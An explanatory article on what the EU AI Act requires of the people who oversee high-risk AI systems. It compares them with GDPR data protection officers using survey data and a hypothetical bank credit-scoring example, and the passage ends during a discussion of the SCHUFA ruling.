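# Giving human overseers real authority under the EU AI Act

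## What the AI Act requires of the people who oversee high-risk AI

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The law grades AI systems by the harm they could do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It bans some uses, places few or no duties on most systems, and places the heaviest duties on those it calls high-risk. One of these duties is human oversight, which means that a person must be able to watch a high-risk system while it runs, and to overrule it or switch it off.

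The Act classes AI systems as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is part of a product under EU safety legislation, such as the software in a surgical robot. Article 6(2) covers stand-alone systems whose intended use is listed in Annex III. Examples of high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan. The Commission would class a listed system as high-risk whether or not a person takes part in the decision, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal blog's guide to the Commission's draft guidelines.

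The Act splits its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system, but can become a provider, for instance by putting its own brand on someone else's high-risk system or by substantially modifying it.

In a hypothetical case, a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company, which makes the software company the provider and the bank the deployer. The system scores 400 loan applications a day and recommends approval or refusal for each one. The bank has assigned two employees in its lending department to oversee the system, and both report to the head of lending. If they split the work equally and reviewed every application, each would have 200 a day, or under two and a half minutes per application in an eight-hour day with no breaks. Under the instructions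 in the provider's manual, a person at the bank must check every refusal before the letter goes out.

### One duty in two halves

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be able to do. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) quotes most of the list: understand what the system can and cannot do, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, "disregard, override or reverse" it, and bring the system to a safe halt. The Act also calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

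These requirements apply to the system as the provider delivers it. If the bank's software has a clear display and a working override button, the software company has met much of Article 14. Article 26 covers whether anyone at the bank has the authority to press the button.

Article 26(2) sets out the deployer's part of the oversight requirements in a single sentence. In the official wording on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, overseers must be natural persons, meaning individuals and not companies, with "the necessary competence, training and authority". They must also have "the necessary support".

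Summaries of this requirement tend to omit authority. The Commission's own summary, printed above the official text, mentions only "competent human oversight", and Data Protection Report uses almost the same phrase. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes Article 26(2) as a set of competence and training requirements. A footnote in Gardhouse and colleagues reduces it to "competent personnel", although their main text mentions authority. These summaries should not be read as considered legal opinions, but a compliance department that worked from any of them would train its overseers and assume it had met the requirement.

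### What the sentence leaves open

Article 3 of the Act defines several dozen terms, including "notifying authority", "market surveillance authority" and other public bodies, but it does not define the authority of a person who oversees a system. Nor does it define "support", which could mean time, extra staff, software tools, legal advice or a manager who backs an unpopular decision.

The recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, help a little with interpretation, though they are not binding by themselves. Recital 73, on the design of high-risk systems, refers to overseers having the competence, training and authority "to carry out that role". Recital 91, on deployers, similarly refers to overseers fulfilling their tasks properly. So the "necessary" authority is whatever the overseer's job requires, and Article 14(4) describes that job. If the job includes reversing an output,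 an overseer who may not reverse one lacks the necessary authority. This is the best argument for reading "authority" as a recognised power to disregard, reverse or stop the system's output and have that decision take effect.

The meaning of "authority" is still open to argument, though. Suppose the bank requires the head of lending to countersign every override. The button works, and the two overseers know how to use it. The bank will say that they have authority, subject to a sensible second check. A regulator could reply that they can only suggest an override. Article 26 doesn't settle which of them is correct.

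Article 26 also does not stop the bank from telling its overseers how to decide a case or setting a target for how few overrides they make. It gives them no reporting line to senior management, and it does not forbid the bank to dismiss them, discipline them or pass them over for promotion because they overrode the system too often. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all of these points for the data protection officer, so EU legislators already had a model they could have used. Overseers keep whatever protection ordinary employment law gives them. The Act also extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of it, but refusing to follow a credit score is different from reporting a breach.

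The Act is also vague about who the overseer should be. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, an opinion piece for the technology site The Next Web, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly who this person is, how to comply with the duty or how to enforce it. She writes that at many companies the overseer is a former senior employee who lost their job to the software and came back as a contractor to supervise it, but she gives no figures. Contractors are usually easier to dismiss than employees, and the wording of Article 26(2) would allow them to be overseers, since it refers to natural persons, not employees.

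Some evidence suggests that companies have not settled among themselves who is responsible for AI. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers already use AI in their core business. Ten of them raised a need for clearer lines of responsibility. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own networks and asked about AI in general, so the result is weak evidence about overseers in particular.

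### The deployer's freedom to organise

Article 26(3) makes the gaps harder to fill by interpretation. Under it, the duties in paragraphs 1 and 2 do not affect the deployer's other obligations under EU or national law, so employment law still applies. Nor do they affect "the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it puts the provider's oversight measures into practice.

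The bank's freedom to organise oversight covers most of what decides whether an overseer has real power. The bank chooses how many overseers to have, which department they sit in, their hours, their pay and their boss. If a regulator objected that people who check loan decisions should not answer to the head of lending, the bank could reply that Article 26(3) leaves it free to organise reporting lines.

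That freedom is limited because it exists to let deployers carry out oversight measures. A bank that organised its work so that no override could ever take effect would not be carrying out those measures. But most real arrangements will be less blatant, and for those the paragraph favours the deployer.

Article 26(5) also places its duties on the deployer, which must monitor the system and suspend its use when there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The duty to suspend belongs to the organisation and gives no overseer a personal power to suspend the system. Banks meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law, but the Act makes no such allowance for the staffing duty in Article 26(2).

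### How "authority" entered the text

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already mentioned overseers' authority, but in a recital, where it had little force. Recital 48 said that oversight measures should guarantee, where appropriate, that overseers had the necessary competence, training and authority. Since the provider was supposed to identify those measures, the draft in effect left it to the provider to guarantee the authority of the deployer's staff. The articles on "users", as the draft called deployers, imposed no staffing duty, but they already included the user's discretion to organise its own resources.

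In December 2022, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, moved the phrase into the articles. Its position required users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 instead called for overseers who were competent, properly qualified and trained, and who had "the necessary resources" to supervise the system effectively. That list did not include authority.

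The final text has the Council's phrase, followed by "the necessary support". Comparing the drafts suggests that this addition is what remains of Parliament's "resources". The phrase began as background explanation and became a legal duty, but nobody defined authority at any of these stages or added the other detail that a duty needs.

### Must deployers carry out the provider's measures?

The provider's instructions might add the detail that Article 26(2) lacks. For example, a provider could write that a bank's overseers must be able to reverse a refusal without a manager's approval. It is disputed whether this instruction would bind the bank.

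Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act does not require deployers to implement the oversight measures that providers specify. They accept that deployers must follow the instructions for use, but say this general obligation "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms". They read the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) as requiring deployers only to observe the system passively and suspend its use when a risk appears. On their account, the only explicit oversight duty left for the deployer is to find suitable people.

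The wording of the Act mostly suggests that deployers must implement the provider's oversight measures. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they use the system as the instructions direct. Article 13(3)(d) requires those instructions to include the human oversight measures from Article 14, so the deployer has to follow those measures too. Article 26(3) also fits this reading. It protects the deployer's freedom in "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which would be strange if the deployer could skip them.

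Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of credit-scoring and certain insurance systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. Under Article 27(1)(e), the assessment must describe how the deployer implements human oversight measures "according to the instructions for use". Gardhouse and colleagues quote other items from this list earlier in their paper but omit this one. It is hard to see how the bank could describe how it implements measures it had decided to ignore.

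They leave out a decent argument for their side. Parliament's 2023 draft would have expressly required deployers to implement human oversight according to the requirements of the regulation, but the final Article 26 does not include that clause. A lawyer for the bank could argue that the legislators considered an express duty and dropped it. A lawyer for the regulator would answer that they dropped it because Article 26(1) already covered it. No court has had to decide between these arguments because the obligations do not apply yet.

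On balance the duty probably exists, but its extent depends on what the vendor writes in the manual. Under the invented manual, the bank must check every refusal before the letter goes out, so a bank that sent refusals automatically would breach Article 26(1). If the only instruction were to "ensure appropriate human oversight", the bank could hardly breach it. Vendors of credit-scoring software have little reason to fill their manuals with requirements that are expensive for customers.

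### The dates, and what the 2026 amendment changed

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date when it came into force on 27 July 2026. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

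The regulation makes 43 numbered changes to the AI Act. None changes the wording of Article 14 or Article 26, but several change the provisions around them.

- The Commission's guidelines on applying the Act must now cover Article 26, which makes them an obvious place to explain "authority". EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a notice on a Cypriot organisation's website, lists guidelines on deployers' obligations among the Commission's plans for 2026.
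- For systems embedded in products, the Commission can limit parts of Article 14 where product legislation already gives equal or better protection. It has no such power over Article 26. A medical device maker might get some relief, while the hospital would still have to staff the oversight.
- AI in machinery moves out of the Act's direct reach. The Commission must write matching rules into machinery legislation, but the list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 26. A factory may therefore have no duty under the AI Act to assign overseers to an AI safety component in its machines.
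- Article 4, on AI literacy, now asks organisations to support their staff's knowledge of AI and no longer expects a sufficient level of it. As Lewis Silkin point out, the stricter competence and training requirements of Article 26(2) remain.

An exemption for older systems could matter more than any of these changes. If a type and model of high-risk system was on the market before the relevant starting date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank, however, could keep using an unchanged 2027 system with no duties under Article 26, which is why the invented bank's system is one first sold in 2028.

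### Overseer, AI officer and data protection officer

Appointing an "AI officer" does not take care of human oversight, though companies preparing for the Act often assume it does. *AI Officer and DPO* (2026), a comparison from the European Federation of Data Protection Officers (EFDPO), explains that the Act does not regulate the role. Some AI officers promote AI within the company, and others check that the company uses it lawfully. EFDPO sees a conflict of interest in giving both jobs to one person.

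The data protection officer (DPO) advises on and monitors an organisation's compliance with the GDPR. The law does establish that post and give it the protections that overseers lack.

| | Overseer | AI officer | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act, Article 26(2) | None | GDPR, Articles 37 to 39 |
| Who needs one | Deployers of high-risk systems | Nobody, the post is voluntary | Public authorities, and organisations whose core work involves large-scale monitoring or sensitive data |
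| Main work | Watches a particular system and overrides its output where necessary | Promotes AI use, or checks compliance across the organisation | Advises on and monitors data protection |
| Decides individual cases | Yes | Not normally | No |
| Protection specific to the post | None in Article 26 | None | No instructions about the tasks, no dismissal or penalty for performing them, direct access to top management |

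EFDPO considers the DPO a natural candidate for the compliance version of the AI officer's job. It overstates the DPO's role when it says that Article 27(5) of the AI Act requires deployers to involve the DPO in fundamental rights assessments. In the Official Journal of the European Union, Article 27(5) is about a questionnaire template. The link is less direct, because Article 27(4) lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection impact assessment, and the GDPR requires them to seek the DPO's advice on that document.

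Making the DPO an overseer would be a different and doubtful step, because a DPO who approved or refused loans would take part in the processing of personal data that the GDPR expects a DPO to monitor from outside. The bank in the example would also still need its two people in the lending department, and the DPO's legal protections would not cover them.

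## What eight years of data protection officers have shown

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities work together, published *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* in 2024. The report cites an industry estimate that more than 700,000 organisations had registered a data protection officer (DPO) by 2023. That makes the post a large, if uncontrolled, test of whether legal guarantees can give someone real standing to check on the organisation that pays them.

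### What the GDPR promises

Article 37 requires a DPO to have expert knowledge of data protection. Besides advising and monitoring, the DPO must cooperate with the data protection authority under Article 39. The guarantees are in Article 38:

- The organisation must involve the DPO "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue about personal data.
- It must give the DPO the resources that the tasks require.
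- It may not instruct the DPO on how to perform those tasks.
- It may not dismiss or penalise the DPO for performing them.
- The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management.

These guarantees leave employers considerable discretion. A DPO can be an outside contractor, work for several organisations at once, or hold another job in the same organisation if the two don't conflict. The GDPR doesn't require a full-time post, a deputy or a budget that the DPO controls. It also lets the employer dismiss a DPO for reasons unrelated to their DPO tasks.

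### The 2023 investigation

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities examined how organisations treat their DPOs. They contacted 61,962 organisations and DPOs and received 17,490 completed responses, of which 15,108 came from organisations and 2,382 from DPOs. Most of the authorities were gathering facts, but ten opened, planned or continued formal investigations.

One authority handled 10 responses and another handled 10,257, well over half the total. To keep one country from dominating the results, the EDPB calculated a percentage for each authority and reported the median across authorities. The table gives these medians except where it shows a range or a number of states.

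| Guarantee | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Early involvement | 22.54% said the organisation consulted the DPO on data protection issues all the time, and 28.00% said 75–99% of the time |
| Resources | 45.82% of DPOs worked full time, several organisations shared 33.97% of DPOs, and 47.04% of DPOs with a budget managed it themselves |
| No instructions | 13.82% said the DPO received instructions about the tasks, and the figure was above 20% in eight states |
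| No dismissal or penalty | Between 0% and 4.35%, depending on the state, reported either |
| Direct reporting | 45.64% said the DPO reported to top management once or twice a year, and in four states 30% or more said nobody expected any reporting |

DPOs who work full time do not necessarily spend all of that time on the role. The authorities also asked what share of their working hours full-time DPOs could spend on it, and on average only 35.4% of organisations and 22.2% of DPOs put it above 90%. The most common second role was in legal or compliance work.

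The authorities then asked whether the DPO's resources were sufficient. The share of respondents who said they were ranged from 38% to 100% across authorities, and was above half for 19 of the 23 in the EDPB's chart. Public bodies did worse than private organisations. In the four countries where the authority surveyed only private organisations, an average of 91% considered the resources sufficient, against 66% for the six authorities that surveyed only public bodies. DPOs in the public sector were also less likely to have a deputy (36.4% against 56.3%) or a budget (26.6% against 56.8%). This gap is awkward because the GDPR requires nearly all public bodies to have a DPO.

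In seven states, more than 20% of respondents placed the DPO in top management. A finance director who doubles as DPO can easily reach the board, but may have to assess decisions they helped make, which is the kind of conflict of interest the GDPR forbids.

The results on advice were better. A median of 53.86% said their organisation followed the DPO's opinions "very well", and another 36.43% chose "good". But when organisations went against the advice, only 34.59% said they always recorded why, though the GDPR doesn't expressly require them to.

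### How far to trust the answers

Employers gave 86% of the responses, describing their own compliance to the authority that can fine them. The authorities received replies from about 35% of the organisations they contacted and 12% of the DPOs.

The EDPB published separate averages for organisations and DPOs on some questions, so their answers can be compared for signs that organisations flattered themselves. Among organisations, 60.7% said they followed the DPO's opinions very well, compared with 47.3% of DPOs. Organisations were also more likely to say that the DPO always had enough information (54.7% against 39.5%) and that a written description of the DPO's tasks existed (86.4% against 71.4%). Nearly equal shares of organisations (53.7%) and DPOs (52.4%) said the organisation consulted the DPO at least three-quarters of the time.

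That pattern is consistent with employers rating themselves generously on matters of judgement. But most authorities surveyed either organisations or DPOs, not both, so the two groups largely come from different countries, and differences between countries may explain some of the gap.

National methods differed in other ways. Some authorities questioned a few organisations in a formal investigation, while others sent anonymous questionnaires to thousands. The EDPB found that answers about compliance were generally more favourable in the formal investigations, where respondents had most to lose by admitting a breach. Austria's authority, for example, contacted eleven banks and concluded that they took the DPO's role very seriously. It notes in its national report that all its answers came from the organisations and none from their DPOs (EDPB, 2024).

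The retaliation figure needs the most careful interpretation. The rate of 0% to 4.35% could be low because the ban on dismissing and penalising DPOs worked, or because most DPOs never challenged anyone and so gave their employers no reason to punish them. Retaliation may also have gone unreported, because an employer that reported it would be admitting a breach of the GDPR, and a DPO who had already lost the job would probably not have received the questionnaire. The investigation can't separate these explanations. One authority added that the organisations it surveyed had reported no retaliation but had no safeguards to prevent it.

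The authorities themselves were fairly positive. Ten thought their national results satisfactory overall, while four judged awareness and compliance to be low or insufficient. The Dutch authority rated awareness among its respondents as far above average, though it had surveyed only registered DPOs. The EDPB called the results encouraging in its press release for the investigation, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). It said that most DPOs had clear tasks, received no instructions and thought they had the means to do the job, but that "too many" did not.

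### What DPOs have said since

In April and May 2024, the Confederation of European Data Protection Organisations (CEDPO) put many of the same questions to DPOs directly and anonymously. *In the DPO's Own Words*, by Gaullier, Gilligan and colleagues, reports the answers of 1,120 people. Respondents chose to take part, 78% of them came from Germany or France, and nearly half had ties to a DPO association that belongs to CEDPO, which lobbies for DPOs. The results may therefore over-represent people with a complaint, just as the 2023 results probably under-represent them.

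Only 6% said that their organisation had penalised them for doing the job. That is higher than any national figure from 2023, but CEDPO's question expressly included lost benefits and lost career advancement, which an employer might not count as a penalty. About three times as many reported fear: 20% had worried about their future in the organisation because of their DPO work, and 18% had feared a bad reaction from management. The same share, 18%, had received instructions on how to handle a case and what result to reach. But 57% had experienced none of the pressures on this list.

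Management can get around a DPO without dismissing anyone. Sixteen per cent of respondents said someone had prevented them from working on a project they had just discovered to be non-compliant. Four per cent had found that management had changed their advice on a data breach without telling them. One per cent, roughly a dozen people, had returned from leave to find a negative assessment changed to a positive one under their own name.

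Resources looked worse than in 2023. About 42% of the DPOs had no support staff, and 47% had no budget. Gaullier and colleagues report that 45% considered their resources sufficient, but CEDPO asked only the 594 DPOs with support staff, so the figure for all DPOs could well be lower.

More encouragingly, 82% said they could freely contact the board or senior management, and 68% could take a dissenting opinion directly to top management. Another 26% could do so only after submitting it to their manager or usual contact. Almost all said their organisation followed their advice always (36%) or sometimes (59%), and two-thirds rated their job satisfaction at 7 out of 10 or higher.

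France has surveyed its DPOs repeatedly. *La dernière étude du ministère du Travail réalisée par l’AFPA* (2024), a press release from AFCDP, the French association of data protection professionals, gives the results from January and February 2024, with 3,625 respondents. Among in-house DPOs, 72% said that management listened to their recommendations and regularly followed them. Of all respondents, 62% were invited when top management discussed the GDPR, and 54% were satisfied with how they could do the job.

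But 85% did the job part-time alongside another one, up 16 percentage points from 2019. The number of DPOs in France rose from 21,000 to 34,440 over the same period, with much of the growth in small and medium-sized organisations. The rise in part-time work therefore doesn't necessarily mean that existing DPOs lost hours.

The most recent French figures, from November 2025, are in *Les DPO à l'heure de l'IA* (2026), a report by the French data protection authority, CNIL, on a survey of 2,390 DPOs. Of those surveyed, 77% worked without a team and 66% had no budget. Among internal DPOs, including those shared by several organisations, 60% spent a quarter of their working time or less on the role. A part-time DPO may be enough for a small charity with a mailing list. The resources that Article 38(2) requires depend on the DPO's tasks, so the figures don't show how many of these arrangements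 break it.

### Do stronger safeguards lead to better compliance?

The French data offer some support for the idea. CNIL's *What are the economic benefits of having a DPO for a company?* (2025) draws on the 2024 survey and interviews with ten DPOs. The survey answers varied most along two dimensions, the size of the company and whether it regarded compliance as an opportunity or a constraint. DPOs who said they could carry out their duties fully tended to work for companies that saw compliance as an opportunity. CNIL concluded that DPOs with more time are better able to ensure compliance and so reduce the risk of sanctions.

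I'd be careful with "so".

The analysts measured DPOs' beliefs about compliance, not the number of breaches, complaints or fines. Managers who care about data protection will probably give their DPO more time and also break the law less often, whatever the DPO does.

CNIL's 2026 report has the same difficulty. It divides DPOs into three profiles, from those with almost no time or budget to those who do little else. The share involved in their organisation's AI projects is 43% in the worst-resourced group, 58% in the middle group and 72% in the best-resourced. But 69% of the best-resourced group work in organisations with at least 1,000 staff, compared with 8% of the worst-resourced, so the difference in involvement may reflect large organisations' more formal procedures. A DPO can also be involved in a project without making it lawful.

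A better test would compare places where the legal safeguards differ. The EU's own institutions need the consent of their supervisory authority, the EDPS, to dismiss a DPO mid-term. In the 2023 investigation, the EDPS rated the institutions' awareness and compliance as high. However, Denmark's authority gave the same rating to the municipalities it surveyed, which need no such consent. Both ratings also cover only compliance with the rules on DPOs, not data protection law as a whole.

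Germany and France offer another rough comparison, since German law protects many DPOs against dismissal more strongly than the GDPR does and French law has no equivalent. In CEDPO's survey, 39% of German DPOs thought the existing GDPR rules protected them enough, against 10% of French DPOs, and 85% could take a dissenting opinion directly to top management, against 52% in France. Yet 22% of German DPOs had worried about their future because of their work, against 19% of French DPOs, and 6% reported a penalty, against 7% in France. Protection from dismissal may not reduce fear much, or German DPOs may challenge management more often and meet more resistance. The sample also mixes employees with outside contractors, whom dismissal law doesn't protect in the same way.

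In the surveys, DPOs with better working conditions tended to be more involved and more satisfied, but this doesn't establish that stronger legal safeguards cause better compliance. To show that, researchers would need to compare actual breaches in similar organisations under different rules, or before and after a change in the law.

### Which lessons carry over to overseers

The most useful lesson for the AI Act is that some DPOs still receive instructions on how to do their job, even though the GDPR bans them. The share was a median of 13.82% in answers that came mostly from employers, and 18% in CEDPO's survey. The AI Act has no such ban, so overseers will probably receive at least as many instructions as DPOs do.

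The DPOs' experience with resources also applies to overseers. Article 38(2) of the GDPR is more specific than the AI Act's "necessary support" because it ties resources to a list of tasks, yet many DPOs still have only a day a week and no budget. A DPO's workload is hard to measure, but anyone can count the applications that reach the bank's two overseers and divide them by the hours available. A regulator could therefore set or check a minimum time per case for overseers much more easily than it could decide how many hours a DPO needs.

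If only about a third of organisations always record why they rejected their data protection officer's advice, a voluntary register of overrides would probably have large gaps, especially where a manager had reversed the overseer.

DPOs' direct access to top management is harder to carry over to AI overseers. Three-quarters of the DPOs in CEDPO's survey received 20 or fewer internal queries a month, whereas each overseer at the bank has 200 applications a day. Nobody could take individual loan refusals to the board at that rate. An overseer could still use such access to report broader problems, for instance if the system kept refusing applicants with foreign qualifications, or if the head of lending set a limit on overrides.

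Overseers are also likely to have less standing than DPOs. In CEDPO's survey, 88% of DPOs had at least three years' experience in the role, and about a fifth of the internal ones were attached to top management. An overseer may be a junior member of the lending team whose promotion depends on the head of lending. Any guarantee that works for DPOs partly because they are senior would be weaker for overseers.

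Regulators would also find overseers harder to reach than DPOs. Organisations must give their DPO's contact details to the data protection authority, so in 2023 several authorities could write to every registered DPO in their country. Article 26 does not require deployers to do the same for overseers. A market surveillance authority would have to ask deployers for the overseers' names before it could repeat the investigation with them.

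DPOs are least comparable to human overseers in their power to decide. The GDPR keeps DPOs out of the decisions they monitor, and the same rule would make an overseer's job impossible. Even with every guarantee in Article 38, a DPO only gives advice, which the organisation can lawfully reject. The same guarantees would therefore not be enough to make an overseer's override take effect.

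## The power to override a decision and stop a system

Overseers need a power that data protection officers lack, because their role under the AI Act includes changing what happens to a particular loan applicant, patient or job candidate. Article 14(4)(d) covers overriding outputs, Article 14(4)(e) covers stopping the system, Article 14(5) covers checking biometric matches and Article 26(5) covers suspending use. These provisions are much clearer about what someone must be able to do than about who in the organisation may do it.

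### Who may use each power

Article 14(4)(d), as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that overseers be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An overseer at the bank could therefore assess an application by hand, decide against the system's score, or undo a refusal after the letter has gone out. Undoing a refusal helps the applicant least, because they may have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate by then.

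The paragraph gives these abilities to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned", who at the bank are the two employees in the lending department. But the duty applies only to the provider, the software company, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". If the bank's IT department disabled the override button for everyone below the head of lending, the software company would not have broken any rule. Any breach would be the bank's, under Article 26(2).

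Article 14(4)(e) requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For credit scoring, the safe state is presumably one in which no refusals go out and half-finished applications wait for a person. Article 14 has no rule about restarting, so the stop button would still meet the Act's requirement if the head of lending restarted the system five minutes after an overseer stopped it.

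The strictest provision is Article 14(5), which applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two to come from different organisations and one of them to be the person operating the system. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive people of their liberty.

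A deployer may not act on a match unless two people confirm it, so a person's refusal has a legal consequence. This veto is limited, though, because the text doesn't say that a refusal is final, and a deployer could try to find a third person who agrees.

A deployer that has to suspend a risky system under Article 26(5) must also inform the market surveillance authority and the provider or distributor without undue delay. The article does not specify who inside the organisation judges whether there is a risk. But a deployer such as a bank notices problems only through its staff. This gives overseers some leverage, because a written warning from one of them would make it hard for the bank to argue later that it had no reason for concern.

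Banks probably still have a duty to suspend use of a system despite their special rule on monitoring, though they might argue otherwise. In the text published by the European Commission, the rule mentions only "the monitoring obligation", while suspending use and informing the authorities are separate duties in the same paragraph.

### Four questions about an override

A regulator can learn more by asking a bank for its rules on a single override than by asking whether its overseers have authority, because every bank will answer yes to the second question.

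A regulator could start by checking which outputs the overseers may change. A bank might let them refuse loans that the system approved but not approve loans that it refused, since only the second kind of change exposes the bank to a bad debt. Overseers would then be unable to help an applicant who was wrongly refused. The bank can legitimately require overseers to follow lending law and a general credit policy, as it would any loan officer. However, a policy that forbids lending below a certain score would again take away their power to reverse refusals.

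Overseers' authority also depends on when an override takes effect. If a bank requires the head of lending to countersign every override, but the refusal letter goes out before that signature, the overseers can only make suggestions. They can at least delay a refusal if the software holds the letter until the head of lending decides.

The regulator should also ask who may reverse an override and what record must be kept when they do. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the system's automatically generated logs that are under their control for at least six months. Those logs could show that the system recommended a refusal and that someone changed it, but they need not include the reasons for that change or for a manager's decision to reverse it. To prove that its overseers had authority, a bank would need a register of overrides that records both the overseer's and the manager's reasons.

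Finally, a rule must settle what happens to a case during a dispute, because delay usually helps or harms the person affected. It harms a traveller whom border guards hold during an argument about a face match, but helps a bank customer whose account is about to close. For a loan applicant, a late answer is better than a wrong refusal unless the seller of the house won't wait. A sensible rule picks the default that does the least damage to the person affected and sets a deadline.

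### Advising, delaying and blocking

The answers to these questions place an overseer in one of three positions.

| Power | If management disagrees | The applicant's letter meanwhile | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | It goes ahead | Goes out | Ignoring the advice costs nothing |
| Delay | It waits for a fixed time or a senior review, then goes ahead | Stays in the system until then | Management can wait it out |
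| Block | It needs the overseer's agreement, or a reversal by someone the rules name | Stays in the system until one of them decides | A mistaken overseer can hold up a sound decision |

A power to advise doesn't satisfy Article 26(2) when it is read with Article 14(4)(d), because someone who can only advise cannot "override or reverse" anything. It is less clear whether a power to delay is enough. If an overseer can hold a loan refusal for two days, after which the head of lending sends it anyway, the applicant has gained a second look by the head of lending.

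To reverse an outcome, at least for loans, an overseer must be able to replace a decision as well as block it. If the overseer only blocks a refusal, the letter isn't sent, but the applicant still has no loan.

Overseers make mistakes too, and people sometimes override outputs that were accurate or fair, which is an argument against giving overseers so much power. It is a reason to have someone review overrides, but little reason to give that job to the department that wants the output. The risk of mistakes is also a stronger argument against letting overseers stop the whole system than against letting them override single decisions, because one bad override affects one loan, while stopping the bank's system for a day holds up 400 applications. It would be reasonable to let overseers decide individual cases and pause the system until someone senior has looked into the problem.

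### What researchers mean by effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer needs four things before the law can expect anything of them: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce risk. These conditions come from a philosophical argument about what a person would need to reduce risk, which the paper takes to be the purpose of oversight.

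They use "causal power" to mean that the overseer can make a relevant difference. How much this takes depends on the setting. A factory robot might need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it might be enough if the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. They exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an environment in which people ignore the overseer's actions by default. A bank where the head of lending reverses every override would be such an environment, even if its software is good.

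Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they have no means to prevent. They propose dividing the work into at least three layers. Some people would correct single outputs in real time, others would look for patterns across many cases and have the system retrained, and compliance staff would enforce legal and contractual duties. On this view, giving the bank's two overseers every power would be a mistake. Someone handling 200 applications a day would struggle to notice that refusals are gradually rising for one group of customers.

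*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) questions whether the bank's employees are overseers at all. It separates people who form part of a decision from people who correct it. A person is constitutive, or a "gate", if the process can't produce a decision without them. A person is corrective, or a "switch", if the process runs by itself and they can step in to change or stop it. An AI system that acts only when someone approves has a gate, while one that acts unless someone vetoes within 30 seconds has a switch, even though the person may be looking at the same screen in both cases.

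Baum and Laux argue that human oversight is always corrective. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case is part of the process rather than an overseer of it. The bank's two employees are a gate for refusals, because the provider's manual requires a person to check each one, and a switch for approvals, which go ahead unless the employees intervene. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles but expect conflicts of interest and a loss of critical distance. Their remedies include a structurally independent overseer at a higher layer and software that shows when the person's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

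The distinction is useful, but the AI Act doesn't follow it. The two-person check in Article 14(5) is a gate by their definition, and it stands in the article headed "Human oversight". (Baum and Laux say they aren't trying to interpret the Act's own terms.)

A gate, which requires an overseer's approval before a decision takes effect, helps preserve the overseer's authority. If a bank needs the overseer's signature before it can refuse someone, a manager who disagrees has to obtain that signature or find a way round it. If the refusal takes effect unless the overseer objects, the manager can keep the overseer busy until the time to object has passed. The weakness of a gate is that an overseer with two minutes per case may approve every refusal.

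### When is human involvement "meaningful" under the GDPR?

The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply yet, but data protection law already requires something similar. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let people obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

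An obvious way for organisations to avoid the rule is to have an employee press a button at the end. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, which say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision". This wording is close to that of Article 26(2), and it specifies that the authority is for changing the decision.

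In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder to rely on a human's power to override a system. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

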